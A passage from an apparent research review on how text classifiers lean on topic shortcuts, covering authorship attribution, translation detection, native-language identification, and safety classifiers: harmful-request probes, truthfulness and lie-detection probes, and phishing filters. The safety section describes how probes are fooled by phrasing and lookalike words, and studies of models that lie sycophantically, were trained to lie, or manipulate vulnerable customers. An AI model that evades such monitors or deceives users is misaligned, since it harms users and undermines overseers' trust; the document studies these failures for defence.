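| Guessing | 8.3 | 41.7 | 50.0 | 55 |

Altakrori and colleagues go too far in attributing cross-group errors to the change of topic. Six of the 11 possible wrong answers are in the other group, so 55 percent of errors would be cross-group even if topic had no influence. Stylometric and part-of-speech features produce close to that share of cross-group errors, and their errors seem to come mostly from an incomplete picture of each writer's style. Word n-grams are almost as accurate as stylometric features, but 79 percent of their errors are cross-group, so they fail for a different reason.

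The first setup is a probe, so the pre-trained BERT and RoBERTa models stayed frozen. Frozen BERT was right on a third of the articles and had the highest same-group error of any method, so it followed the topic and represented style poorly. Fine-tuning the whole model might have changed this, though 120 articles is very little to fine-tune on.

In the second setup, the researchers trained a separate language model for each author, starting from BERT or RoBERTa, and chose the author whose model predicted the article best. The BERT version chose the wrong group for 40 percent of the articles. When it chose the right group, it identified the right author 86 percent of the time, the same rate as part-of-speech n-grams. Those articles may have been easier, but the model had evidently learned a good deal about individual writers. This doesn't fit very well with Altakrori and colleagues' suggestion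 that pre-trained models do badly because they represent "color" and "colour" almost identically, which would erase a useful clue to the writer.

This difference did not appear in an ordinary cross-topic test. On the same *Guardian* data, a variant of the BERT author models scored 71.1 percent and part-of-speech n-grams scored 71.0. In the topic confusion task, they scored 52.1 and 72.0. This is probably because all the authors wrote about a single topic in the cross-topic training data, so topic couldn't serve as a shortcut for telling them apart. In the topic confusion task, topic does help distinguish the authors in training, but it is misleading in testing.

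However, a correct answer doesn't prove that the classifier relied on style. A columnist may write about housing in both the politics and the society sections, and a classifier could identify the columnist by that interest. Swapping whole newspaper sections can't remove this form of topic leakage.

### Masking infrequent words

The masked rows in the table use a method that Efstathios Stamatatos introduced in 2017. It keeps the most frequent English words, as counted in the British National Corpus, and replaces each letter of the remaining words with an asterisk and each digit with a hash sign. In "The minister resigned in 2019", "the" and "in" stay, "minister" becomes eight asterisks and "2019" becomes four hash signs. The classifier then counts sequences in the masked text as usual. Altakrori and colleagues chose the number of words to keep separately for each configuration, and this number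 averaged about 1,650.

Masking cut the cross-group error of word n-grams from 29.6 to 15.3 percent and left the same-group error unchanged at 7.9 percent, as expected if masking removes topic and preserves style. Some topic information remained, since two thirds of the remaining errors were cross-group. The 1,650 words left unmasked include some, like "government", that are more common in some sections of a newspaper than in others.

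In the ordinary cross-topic test on this data, masking raised the accuracy of word n-grams from 77.7 to 77.9 percent and that of character n-grams from 77.3 to 80.9 percent. But masking suits authorship attribution because function words reveal a lot about who wrote a text. In argument mining, where content matters more, Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues found that hiding all open-class words lowered macro F1 by 0.16.

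Masking words with asterisks also hides their grammar. *POSNoise* (2020) therefore replaces topical words with their part-of-speech tags, so "minister" becomes a noun tag, and uses a predefined list to decide which words to keep. The *Guardian* results suggest that the grammar is worth keeping, since adding part-of-speech and stylometric features to masked word n-grams raised accuracy from 76.8 to 83.3 percent, the best result in the topic confusion task.

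### How much topic could contribute: translated text

Masking requires some idea of which words are topical. Borah, Pylypenko and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Spurious Correlation in Classification*, also wanted an estimate that works without that knowledge. Their task is to distinguish translated text from text originally written in the same language. Translations differ in subtle ways, for example by following the grammar of the source language too closely. The data are 42,000 German paragraphs from the European Parliament, about half of them translated from Spanish. Earlier work had found that a BERT classifier relied partly on place names, because the translations mention Spanish places and the originals German ones.

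Borah and colleagues sort the paragraphs into topics with a topic model that never sees the labels. They then ask how accurate a program would be if it knew only a paragraph's topic and always gave the more common label in that topic:

accuracy = Σ max(originals in topic i, translations in topic i) / (all paragraphs),

where the sum runs over the topics. Suppose one topic has 60 originals and 40 translations, and another has 15 originals and 35 translations. The program is right on 60 + 35 of 150 paragraphs, or 63 percent.

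On the real data, the result ranged from 0.55 to 0.62 depending on the topic model and the number of topics. Borah and colleagues call 0.62 the "topic floor" and recommend using it as the baseline instead of 0.5. The fine-tuned BERT classifier reached 0.92.

They also describe 0.62 as an upper bound on how well topic can predict the label, which is harder to accept. The measure assigns each paragraph to one topic and ignores anything more specific. If paragraphs about fishing mention Galicia when they are translations and Hamburg when they are originals, a classifier can use the place names even though fishing is perfectly balanced between the two. Borah and colleagues acknowledge that the measure may also err in the other direction, because some of the words that define the topics, such as certain verb forms, may be genuine signs of translation.

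The measure also rises with the number of topics, and would reach 1 if every paragraph had its own topic. The effect is small here, since the expected value is about 0.53 with 207 equally large topics and no link between topic and label. It could be serious on a dataset of a few hundred texts.

Two further experiments remove information from the text. In the first, Borah and colleagues replaced the names of people, places and organisations with general tags and retrained BERT. Accuracy fell from 0.92 to 0.89. The effect of names is probably larger than this drop suggests, because the software used to find names had missed more than half of them in a separate check, and "alpen" (Alps) was still among the words that counted most towards the label "original".

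In the second experiment, they replaced every word with its part-of-speech tag and trained a smaller BERT on the tags. It reached 0.78. The tags contain no place names or other topic words, so grammar alone is enough to score far above the topic floor. The difference between 0.78 and 0.92 can't be attributed to topic alone, since word choice and verb forms can also mark a translation.

### Adversarial training

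Researchers can also try to train the classifier to ignore topic instead of editing the text. Kumar, Wintner and colleagues (2019) do this in *Topics to Avoid* for native-language identification, where a program predicts a writer's first language from English text. A typical learner's mistake, such as a misused preposition, would be a useful clue. But writers also mention their own countries, and a classifier can learn to predict Swedish from the word "Stockholm".

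Their system has three parts. An encoder turns the text into a list of numbers, a classifier predicts the native language from those numbers, and an "adversary" tries to recover the topic from the same numbers. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Keep the encoder fixed and train the adversary to recover the topic.
2. Keep the adversary fixed and train the encoder and classifier to predict the language while making the adversary's output uniform, so that it gives every topic the same probability.

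With a single adversary, the second step appeared to succeed, but the adversary could recover the topic again after retraining because the encoder had only stored the information differently. Kumar and colleagues therefore train a new adversary in each round, keep the old ones, and pick one of them at random at every training step. This makes it harder for the encoder to store the topic in a form the adversaries can't detect.

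They tested this on essays by learners of English and on Reddit posts. For the essays, "new" means essays on a question withheld from training. The Reddit training posts come from forums about Europe, and "new" means posts from other forums. The table gives accuracy in percent. Guessing would get about 9% on the essays and 10% on Reddit.

| Method | Essays, familiar | Essays, new | Reddit, familiar | Reddit, new |
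|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural classifier | 62.0 | 58.3 | 52.5 | 25.7 |
| With adversaries | 61.9 | 60.4 | 48.8 | 22.9 |
| Top 20 words per language masked, then retrained | not reported | not reported | 38.7 | 21.9 |
| Function words, part-of-speech sequences and sentence length | 55.3 | 50.9 | 21.2 | 18.5 |

Kumar and colleagues' conclusion that their method generalizes better holds for the essays but not for Reddit. On the essays, where the generalization gap was 4 points, the method gained 2.1 points on new questions and lost almost nothing on familiar ones. On Reddit, where the gap was 27 points, it did worse than the ordinary classifier on both familiar and new forums.

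The method did make the classifier less dependent on topic words. When the researchers masked the 20 words most closely tied to each language in the familiar Reddit test posts, without retraining, the ordinary classifier lost 19.7 points and the adversarial one lost 10.1. On the new forums, they lost 4.7 and 1.3. The ordinary classifier's 4.7-point loss helps explain the disappointing result. Swedes presumably mention Sweden more often than others do in any forum, so the shortcut still works there to some extent, and a classifier that gives it up is at a disadvantage. A test on new forums therefore can't show whether a classifier has learned little about style or has stopped using country names. A swapped design, such as testing on Swedes who write about Greece, could separate the two explanations.

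The researchers' definition of topic may be another reason. They compute log-odds ratios between words and *languages*, then combine them into a probability for each language, so the adversary's target is a simple word-based guess at the label itself. For the Reddit data, the top words are nearly all geographical, but any word that Swedes overuse for linguistic reasons also counts as "topic", and the training discourages the encoder from representing it.

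The success of adversarial training also depends on how it is done. Gradient reversal, a more common version that trains the encoder and adversary at the same time, got 12.7 percent on the essays, barely better than guessing. Two methods for identifying the words that the successful version relied on also gave different results. Attention scores pointed to only function words and punctuation, while a gradient-based method still found "greece", "romania" and "finland".

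### Training pairs from the same conversation

A third approach changes which texts the model compares, without altering the texts or the training procedure. *Same Author or Just Same Topic?* fine-tunes RoBERTa on 210,000 triples of Reddit posts. Each triple has a first post, a second by the same author and a third by someone else, and the model learns to place the two posts by the same author closer together. In the three versions of the training set, the third post comes from the same conversation as the first, the same forum, or anywhere in the collection. The researchers trained models on each version and tested them on all three. Guessing would be right half the time.

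| Where the other author's post came from in training | Tested: same conversation | Tested: same forum | Tested: anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same conversation | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Same forum | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Anywhere | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

The model trained without any control scores highest on the easiest test, where subject matter is still informative, but its score drops 18 points when both candidates could share the first post's subject. The model trained on conversations scores 7 points lower on the easiest test and drops 2 points when both candidates could share the subject.

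Choosing posts from the same conversation doesn't completely remove content as a clue. The other author's post always comes from the same conversation as the first post, but the same author's second post does so only 27 percent of the time. A model could therefore learn the opposite shortcut, that similar content means a different author. That rule would fail on tests where the other author's post can come from any conversation, but the model is slightly more accurate on those tests, so it probably didn't learn much of it. Some content also helps distinguish authors within a conversation. If one post mentions "my husband" and another "my wife", they are probably by different people.

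The researchers also tested style directly against content. Given an informal sentence, a model had to choose between an informal sentence about something else and a formal paraphrase of the first. Other items contrasted, for example, simple and complex wording. Ordinary RoBERTa chose the matching style 5 percent of the time. Training raised this to 24 percent without content control, 32 percent with control by forum, and 42 percent with control by conversation. Even the best model chose content more often than style, although the test is hard because the paraphrase shares many words with the original.

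Fine-tuning on conversations made models worse at a task where content couldn't help. On a test of matching styles between unrelated sentences, ordinary RoBERTa scored 0.80 and the fine-tuned models scored 0.71. Many of the items that the models got wrong after training were ambiguous, so the real loss may be smaller. The best model had also learned rather shallow features. It clustered posts by whether they ended with a full stop, contained line breaks or used curly apostrophes, and the type of apostrophe may depend more on a person's phone than on their writing style.

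### Authorship models built on large language models

Newer systems use much larger models, but size doesn't necessarily help with style. *From Small to Large Language Models* (2025) compares word counts with language-model representations on 65 of the *Federalist Papers*, the eighteenth-century essays in support of the US Constitution. The classifier was less certain about the author when it used the representations than when it used word counts, and representations from GPT and Llama did worse than those from BERT and RoBERTa. The paper attributes this to large models mainly capturing meaning and giving less weight to function words. This explanation fits the frozen BERT results on the *Guardian*, but a difference in overall accuracy can't confirm it.

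Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025), in *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification*, try to measure style separately from content. A language model first rewrites two texts in a neutral style. A second prompt shows the neutral and original versions of text 1 as an example, followed by the neutral version of text 2. The score is the log-probability the model assigns to the original text 2. Since the neutral version already supplies the content, the example should raise the score mainly if the two texts share a style. To make scores comparable, the researchers repeat this with other texts as the example and adjust the score using the results.

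They tested the method on Reddit data from PAN, a series of competitions in text forensics. The task is to decide whether two adjacent paragraphs have the same author. In the first version of the task, a change of subject can reveal a change of author, and in the third version the organisers limited this clue. The table gives F1 scores in percent for the 2023 and 2024 editions.

| Method | 2023, little topic control | 2023, strict control | 2024, little topic control | 2024, strict control |
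|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style transfer, 24 billion parameters | 77.8 | 68.3 | 84.4 | 68.7 |
| Style transfer, 1 billion parameters | 73.8 | 61.9 | 81.0 | 63.0 |
| Multilingual authorship model built on Llama | 81.4 | 52.0 | 81.7 | 49.8 |
| STAR, an authorship model trained on labelled texts | 79.5 | 59.8 | 79.8 | 58.0 |
| Model trained on same-conversation pairs | 69.3 | 63.9 | 70.2 | 65.0 |

STAR scored about 20 points lower under strict topic control in both years. The Llama-based model had the best score in the table on the first task of 2023 and the worst on the third, a loss of 29 points. The model from *Same Author or Just Same Topic?* lost only about 5 points each year. It had the lowest scores with little topic control, but under strict control it beat every method except the largest style-transfer model. The versions of the task may also differ in difficulty for other reasons, so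 these losses aren't generalization gaps.

The style-transfer method also has drawbacks. It runs a large model several times for every pair of texts, and Miralles-González and colleagues took the additional example texts from the same dataset, which wouldn't be possible for an anonymous letter. With its largest model, the method still lost 9 to 16 points under strict control, so the neutral version probably doesn't cancel out all the content.

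The strongest current models can name an author without any comparison text. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, and it named the reviewer of 55 percent of them. The reviews had never been public, so the model can't have memorised who wrote them. But it could have recognised a reviewer's specialism rather than their writing style.

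To measure how well a model can identify authors from subject knowledge, the researchers took 34 recent papers on language processing and asked Claude Opus 5.5 to name two people who work on each paper's problem. It named one of the paper's authors in 12 percent of cases when given five keywords, and in 53 percent when given the title and abstract. When it read the full text and had to name the author, it was right 76 percent of the time. Style may not explain all of that increase, because a full paper also contains more specific content and sometimes citations of the authors' own work. With 34 papers, the difference between 53 and 76 percent is only eight papers.

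Desai and colleagues also had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts to disguise the author's style while preserving the content. On a separate set of private peer reviews, this lowered the accuracy of Opus 5.5 and Argon from about 41 percent to 15 percent. On the full set of 120 papers, the accuracy of Opus 5.5 fell only from 34.7 to 31.4 percent. Paper authors therefore seem recognisable mostly by what they write about, while wording matters more for recognising reviewers. This division is rough, because rewriting can leave traces of style or lose small details of content.

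Topic is legitimate evidence for someone who only wants to know who wrote a text. It becomes a shortcut when an investigator needs to recognise an author writing about a new topic. Neither the keyword test nor the rewriting test covers that case, because both keep the author's usual topic. The topic confusion task covers it by changing the topic.

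## Classifiers used for AI safety: harmful requests, truthfulness and phishing

Developers also use text classifiers to block harmful requests to chatbots, to check whether a language model is producing falsehoods, and to catch fraudulent emails. Tests of these classifiers on new data often change several things at once. For example, a phishing filter trained on fake bank messages might be tested on three other kinds of message. A fake message from a tax office has a new topic, a fake bank message written as a chatty personal note has a new style, and a request for gift cards from a supposed colleague is a new kind of attack. Reliance on topic words could explain why the filter misses the tax office message, but a drop in its overall score could come from any of these changes.

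### Probes that flag malicious requests

A language model's internal representations of harmful and harmless requests often form separate clusters when plotted. As a safeguard that takes little compute, developers could therefore train a probe on these representations and block the requests it flags. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested such probes on seven open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They trained a support vector machine, a standard method for drawing a boundary between two classes, on the last layer's representation of the final token in each request.

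Accuracy was above 98 percent when the test and training requests came from the same datasets. The researchers then trained probes on harmless requests from the Alpaca dataset and harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. They tested these probes on Dolly, which contains only harmless requests, and on HarmBench and AdvBench, which contain only harmful ones. The table shows the percentage of requests that the probes flagged as malicious, for the largest model in each family.

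| Model | Harmful training data | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 27B | BeaverTailsEval | 20.8 | 16.5 | 21.7 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 10.2 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | BeaverTailsEval | 14.4 | 13.0 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 72B | BeaverTailsEval | 12.4 | 21.0 | 36.2 |
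| Qwen 2.5, 72B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.2 | 2.5 | 6.9 |

Across all seven models, no probe caught more than 43.4 percent of the harmful requests in an unseen dataset. A lower threshold would catch more of them but also raise the already high number of false alarms. In nine of the 14 combinations of model and training data, the probe flagged a larger share of Dolly's harmless requests than of HarmBench's harmful ones.

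The form of the requests may explain this odd result. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca consists mostly of commands, so a probe can separate the two by whether a request is a question. HarmBench and AdvBench contain mostly commands and Dolly contains many questions, so the same rule would classify most of the harmful requests as harmless and many of the harmless ones as harmful.

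Wang and colleagues also trained Naive Bayes classifiers, which only compare how often words and short word sequences occur in each class. Their accuracy on familiar datasets ranged from 84 to 100 percent and was mostly above 95 percent. This shows that a classifier could pass the usual test without any understanding of harm. It doesn't prove that the probes used the same cues, since two classifiers can reach the same score in different ways. Probes on a model's first layer, which does very little processing, also scored 94 to 98 percent.

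### Harmless requests with a suspicious form

To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request with something harmless, keeping the grammar and length, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes had flagged nearly all the original requests, and they still flagged 63 to 92 percent of the harmless versions, or 78 percent on average. (The paper reports these as accuracies of 8 to 37 percent, the share correctly passed as harmless.) When GPT-4o reworded the harmless versions to remove the original phrasing, the probes flagged at most 17 percent.

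This is almost the reverse of the topic-word shortcut, because the subject changed while the phrasing stayed the same, and the probes mostly followed the phrasing. In argument mining, function words and sentence patterns looked like safer evidence than topic words. But a phrase like "how to make a" also appears in harmless requests, such as a question about baking a loaf, and it can mislead a classifier if it is much more common in the harmful training data than in the harmless data.

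However, GPT-4o was instructed to choose replacements that sounded or looked like the harmful words, and one of the examples turned "launder money" into "lauder clothes". A language model may well treat "lauder" as a misspelling of "launder", so the disguised harmful word could have caused some of the flags. Rewording the sentences probably removed many of these lookalikes along with the phrasing, so it can't show which of the two caused the flags.

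### False alarms caused by alarming words

XSTest, a collection of prompts that Röttger and others released in 2023, includes harmless requests with alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process", which is about stopping a computer program. Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 40 to 80 percent of these requests as harmful, compared with 5 to 21 percent of the ordinary harmless requests in Dolly.

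They conclude that the probes also rely on trigger words. This is likely, but many XSTest prompts are also how-to questions, and that phrasing may have contributed. Comparing "how to kill a Python process" with "how to stop a Python process" would isolate the effect of the word "kill".

Whether a request is harmful depends partly on its subject, so banning words like "kill" as evidence would not work. A good classifier has to consider "kill" together with what is being killed.

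The language models themselves seem able to do this to some extent. Wang and colleagues asked three of them directly whether requests were harmful, and the models were right on 96.5 to 100 percent of the requests from Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. The models therefore probably contained the information needed, but the probes' training data didn't require the probes to use it. However, these datasets were already public, so the models may have been trained on them. The paper also gives no such scores for XSTest or the altered requests, where the probes raised most of their false alarms. All these figures are from 2025 and concern probes on open models, so they aren't estimates of how often today's commercial chatbots refuse harmless requests.

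### Truthfulness probes on new topics

Other probes try to detect whether a statement is true from a language model's internal representation of it. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, tested their probe only on topics left out of its training. They collected 6,084 statements on six topics, mostly by filling in sentence templates from reference tables. "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" is true, and replacing the 1 with a value from another row, such as 34, makes it false. Because the true and false versions share a template, the topic is almost no help in predicting the label.

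For each topic, they trained a small neural network on the other five topics and tested it on that one. The table gives accuracy in percent, using the layer that worked best on average for OPT and Llama 2, two language models from Meta. Half the statements are true, so guessing would score about 50%.

| Topic left out | OPT, 6.7B | Llama 2, 7B | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.3 | 92.2 | 53.6 |
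| Inventions | 72.7 | 89.4 | 55.4 |
| Chemical elements | 62.0 | 69.4 | 56.5 |
| Animals | 60.6 | 77.7 | 52.3 |
| Companies | 81.2 | 86.6 | 55.3 |
| Scientific facts | 68.2 | 82.5 | 53.0 |
| Average | 71.0 | 83.0 | 54.3 |

The low scores for BERT suggest that a wording cue shared by all six topics does not explain the results, because a probe on BERT should have been able to use that cue too. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) later reproduced the main results with minor deviations.

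Azaria and Mitchell suggest that cities and companies are easier because the language models' pre-training data contains more about them. But they report no in-topic test scores, so chemical elements may be a harder topic.

The probes were less accurate on 245 sentences that OPT had written, scoring 56 to 64 percent depending on the layer. The probe on one layer classified about 70 percent of the sentences as true. Choosing a new threshold using 30 percent of the sentences raised accuracy on the rest to between 65 and 71 percent. The OPT sentences were less formulaic than the training data, and some were hard to label. For example, the human judges marked "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day" as false, though Azaria and Mitchell note that it is true in winter.

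### Negation and other changes in wording

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) objected that success on a new topic doesn't show that a probe detects truth. They rebuilt the probes on a larger Llama model and tested them on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The ranges in the table cover three layers.

| Topic | Ordinary statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, after training on other negations |
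|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 0.81–0.83 | 0.37–0.41 | 0.53–0.60 |
| Companies | 0.72–0.77 | 0.43–0.56 | 0.57–0.63 |

A probe that completely ignored the word "not" would be wrong on a negated statement whenever it was right on the original, so a probe with an accuracy of 0.82 on ordinary facts would score 0.18 on their negations. The actual scores were about 0.4, so the probes must have responded to negation, but not reliably. The last column is stronger evidence against the probes, because those probes had trained on the original version of every negated statement in the test and on hundreds of negations from the other topic.

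Levinstein and Herrmann also make an argument that doesn't depend on negation. To train a probe, researchers need statements that they can label with confidence, which rules out most disputed or obscure ones. Among the remaining statements, the true ones are nearly the same as the ones that are commonly believed or that appear in textbooks. Testing on a held-out topic can't show that a probe detects common belief instead of truth, because true statements about cities and true statements about animals are both commonly believed.

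*Truth is universal* later proposed a classifier that uses two directions in the model's representation instead of one, which makes it robust to negation. The classifier distinguished simple true and false statements with 94 percent accuracy.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checks whether earlier truth probes did better than a classifier that uses only the wording. The paper's "floor" is this classifier's accuracy when trained on the probe's training data and tested on the probe's test data. Two published probes, one for each of two sizes of Llama 2, were trained on statements about cities and their negations. They scored 0.96 and 0.99 on negated statements about Spanish translations, where the floor was 0.50, so surface wording can't explain their accuracy.

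The wording classifier, which sets the floor, scored 0.00 when trained on statements that one number was larger than another and tested on statements that said "smaller". Presumably it had learned that a large first number goes with "true", which is always wrong once the comparison is reversed. The probe on the smaller Llama 2 scored 0.07, almost as badly as if it had learned the same rule, and the one on the larger model scored 0.55. So how general this kind of probe looks can depend heavily on the test.

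Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, asked whether the probes or the language models are at fault. They kept the facts the same but added typos, negated the statements, translated them or rearranged the words in the style of Yoda from *Star Wars*. They trained new probes on the altered statements, so a low score couldn't be due to wording the probes hadn't seen in training. The probes still separated true from false statements less well as the wording became less like ordinary text. Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' own representations of truth are fragile. If so, a truth probe can fail on unusual wording even if its training data contains no shortcut.

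*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that negation and a change of dataset caused real failures in medical question answering, but that a change of register, such as from formal to informal language, had little effect on the probes.

### New kinds of lying

A change in why a model produces a falsehood can affect a truthfulness probe's performance more than a change of topic. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.3 with five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts about fictional worlds and ethics. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

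A probe trained on any of the five kinds worked well on the others. But AUC fell to about 0.55 on sycophantic lying, where a model abandons its original answer to agree with the user, and on "expectation-inverted" lying, where the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement counts as the lie. A probe trained on expectation-inverted data had an AUC of about 0.28 on the ordinary kinds of truth, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The probe may have partly learned factual truth with the labels reversed, which would be a conflict of definitions more than a failure to generalize.

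A probe trained on all the domains together did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists even though probes trained on one domain may not detect it. This seems right, but the joint probe had training examples from every domain in the test, so its score is closer to an in-topic score and doesn't show that it would detect a kind of lying missing from its training data. The same applies to *DRIFT* (2026), a truthfulness detector that performed consistently on four datasets after training on all four. When trained on a single dataset and given both question and answer, it had an AUC mostly between 0.75 and 0.93 on the other three, which is better evidence of transfer.

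Ying and colleagues can also predict transfer very accurately from the similarity of two probes. If a and b are the probes' weights and Σ is the covariance of the representations in the test data, the similarity is

aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb).

This similarity formula explained 98 percent of the variation in transfer scores. It is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test texts. One of those probes was trained on the test domain and is nearly perfect there, so a probe that agrees with it must also do well. Computing the similarity therefore requires labelled data from the new domain, which could be used to test the other probe directly.

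A perfect cross-topic score doesn't rule out a shortcut. *Rift* (2026) trained a deception probe on honest and false answers about one subject (geography, science or history, with 12 facts each) and tested it on the other two. The probe had an AUC of 1.0 on both, so there was no generalization gap to reduce, but the paper warns that it may have learned the surface structure of the answers. When trained on geography and tested on science, the probe also had an AUC of at least 0.965 at every layer, as one would expect if an easy cue were available from the earliest layers.

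The most realistic tests involve models that have learned to lie. *Did you lie?* describes 13 reasoning models trained to state things that evidence suggested they didn't believe. Detectors generally worked better on more capable models when a prompt had told the model to lie, but every detector based on internal representations or word probabilities did much worse when the lying came from training. A test that used the same prompted lies on new topics would have missed this drop.

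### Phishing filters on unseen sources

Phishing research has a clear example of the vocabulary shortcut. In *Context-Aware Phishing Email Detection Using Machine Learning and NLP* (2026), the words "enron", "vince" and "houston" were strong signs of a legitimate email. Many of the legitimate training emails came from Enron, a Houston energy company whose internal messages became public after its collapse. These emails were labeled legitimate because of their source, just as articles in the news datasets were labeled by website.

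*AURA* (2026) criticises most research on phishing and spam for testing only on data similar to the training data. One of the few exceptions it cites is a filter that was 99.05 percent accurate on familiar data and caught 89.70 percent of the spam in an unseen collection. In newer work, *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026), a dataset of synthetic company emails, also evaluates classifiers only on its own emails, using ten-fold cross-validation.

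*Social Engineering Attack Detection in Corporate Communications* (2026) tests classifiers that use word lists, leaving out one source of emails at a time. Their mean AUC was 0.71 on the four unseen sources that contain both malicious and legitimate emails, compared with 0.73 on a random split. The average gap is small, but the classifiers were already weak on the random split, so their scores had little room to fall, and the AUC on individual sources ranged from 0.62 to 0.84.

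The results are worse for decisions than for rankings. At its default threshold, the classifier recognised only 29 percent of the emails in Nazario, a phishing collection. The paper concludes that the ranking transfers but the threshold doesn't. That fits the results on the four mixed sources, but Nazario contains no legitimate emails, so its AUC is undefined and the ranking there may have failed too.

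The researchers also removed three categories of words that they suspected of revealing the source. The mean AUC stayed at 0.71, but on one source the AUC fell from 0.80 to 0.62. Removing suspicious vocabulary can therefore also remove useful evidence, as it did in native-language identification.

Thresholds matter because most email is legitimate. *CyberCane* (2026) uses a "budget overrun" to measure how far a filter exceeds its intended rate of false alarms. An organisation chooses the share of legitimate emails it is willing to have flagged and sets the threshold on a public collection. In an invented example, it chooses 1 percent, but the filter flags 6 percent of its own legitimate mail, so the overrun is 6. If it receives 10,000 legitimate emails a day, it gets 600 false alarms instead of the expected 100.

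Leaving out a source is an imprecise test of how a filter would handle a new attack. In *The Fragility of Phishing Detection Models*, Bhuiyan and Bhuiyan (2026) distinguish failures caused by a new collection, by a different proportion of phishing emails and by accidental features of the data. Their six public collections include Nazario and Nigerian Fraud, the second of which is known for scams that promise a fortune in return for an advance payment. Withholding Nigerian Fraud changes the topic, the writing style, the kind of fraud and the proportion of malicious emails all at once.

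### Changing one thing at a time

*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) comes closer to separating these changes. It trains classifiers to detect when an AI assistant exploits a customer's vulnerability, in conversations from 12 domains. With one domain left out of training, detection had an AUC of 88.4 percent, within the range of 88.1 to 92.0 percent across different levels of instruction to the assistant. AUC fell by 6.2 points when customers disclosed their vulnerability in unfamiliar phrasing.

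Unfamiliar styles of hiding the manipulation were harder to handle than new domains. Leaving the "covert" style out of training lowered performance by 13.6 points compared with training on it, and leaving out a style that presents plain facts lowered it by 19.8 points. These losses are only roughly comparable because the experiments used different training sets. A developer who tested only on new domains would still have seen little sign of the larger weakness.

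*Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) makes a similar separation for generated text. It leaves out one domain within a benchmark to isolate the effect of topic, and separately tests on a different benchmark. Wang and colleagues' experiment with harmful requests could use the same design. Leaving out one category of harm, such as fraud, while keeping the mix of questions and commands the same in every set would show how much of the probes' failure was due to topic.

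## What a benchmark score can and cannot support

An in-topic score suits a company that sorts complaints about the same products every year, while a cross-topic score is more useful to a website whose users argue about new topics each month.

Many classifiers receive texts on both familiar and new topics. Suppose one is 85 percent accurate on familiar topics and 70 percent accurate on new ones. If a tenth of the texts are about new topics, its expected accuracy is 0.9 × 85 + 0.1 × 70 = 83.5 percent. If half are, it is 77.5 percent. Macro F1 can't be averaged this way, because precision depends on all the texts the classifier labels, so an F1 score for a mixture has to come from a test on a mixture.

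The in-topic score is also a reliable guide to later accuracy only if the topic keeps its link to the label. If public opinion turns against marijuana legalization, a classifier that learned to associate marijuana with arguments for legalization will become less accurate, even though the topic was in its training data.

### Two gaps for one model on one corpus

Two studies measured BERT's in-topic and cross-topic scores on the UKP corpus, using the same three labels, and found very different gaps between the two scores. The scores below are macro F1 on a scale from 0 to 100.

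| | Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues | Waldis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| In-topic score | 66.5 | 67.2 |
| Cross-topic score | 64.2 | 56.6 |
| Gap | 2.3 | 10.6 |
| Training topics, cross-topic model | 7 | about 4 |
| Training topics, in-topic model | 8 | 8 |
| Same amount of training data for both models | no | yes |

The in-topic scores are almost the same, so nearly all of the difference comes from the cross-topic scores. The cross-topic models had fairly similar amounts of training text, roughly 60 percent of the corpus in the first study and half in the second, so the number of training topics is a more likely cause than the number of sentences. But the studies also trained BERT with different settings, and nobody has varied only the number of topics on this corpus, so this explanation is a guess.

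The in-topic score behind the smaller gap comes from a single training run of a model that treated the eight topics as eight separate tasks. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues warn that this score can't be directly compared with the cross-topic scores. An ordinary model trained on all eight topics might have scored higher, which would have widened the gap.

BERT has no single generalization gap. The first cross-topic score is relevant to a developer who has labelled seven topics and expects an eighth, and the second is relevant to one who has labelled four.

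### How much eight topics can tell

The average of 64.2 also hides a lot of variation. These are the scores behind it, now on a scale from 0 to 1, with the in-topic scores from the same study:

| Topic | Cross-topic | In-topic |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 0.473 | 0.571 |
| Cloning | 0.715 | 0.733 |
| Death penalty | 0.595 | 0.595 |
| Gun control | 0.593 | 0.611 |
| Marijuana legalization | 0.703 | 0.724 |
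| School uniforms | 0.698 | 0.707 |
| Minimum wage | 0.710 | 0.716 |
| Nuclear energy | 0.650 | 0.662 |

The cross-topic scores have a standard deviation of about 0.085. When only the random seed changed, the score on a typical topic varied by about 0.011. Papers often report this seed variation as their measure of uncertainty, but it only measures how much the result would change if someone retrained the model and tested it on the same topics.

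To estimate the average over all topics of this kind, one can treat the eight as a random sample. A 95 percent interval for the mean is then

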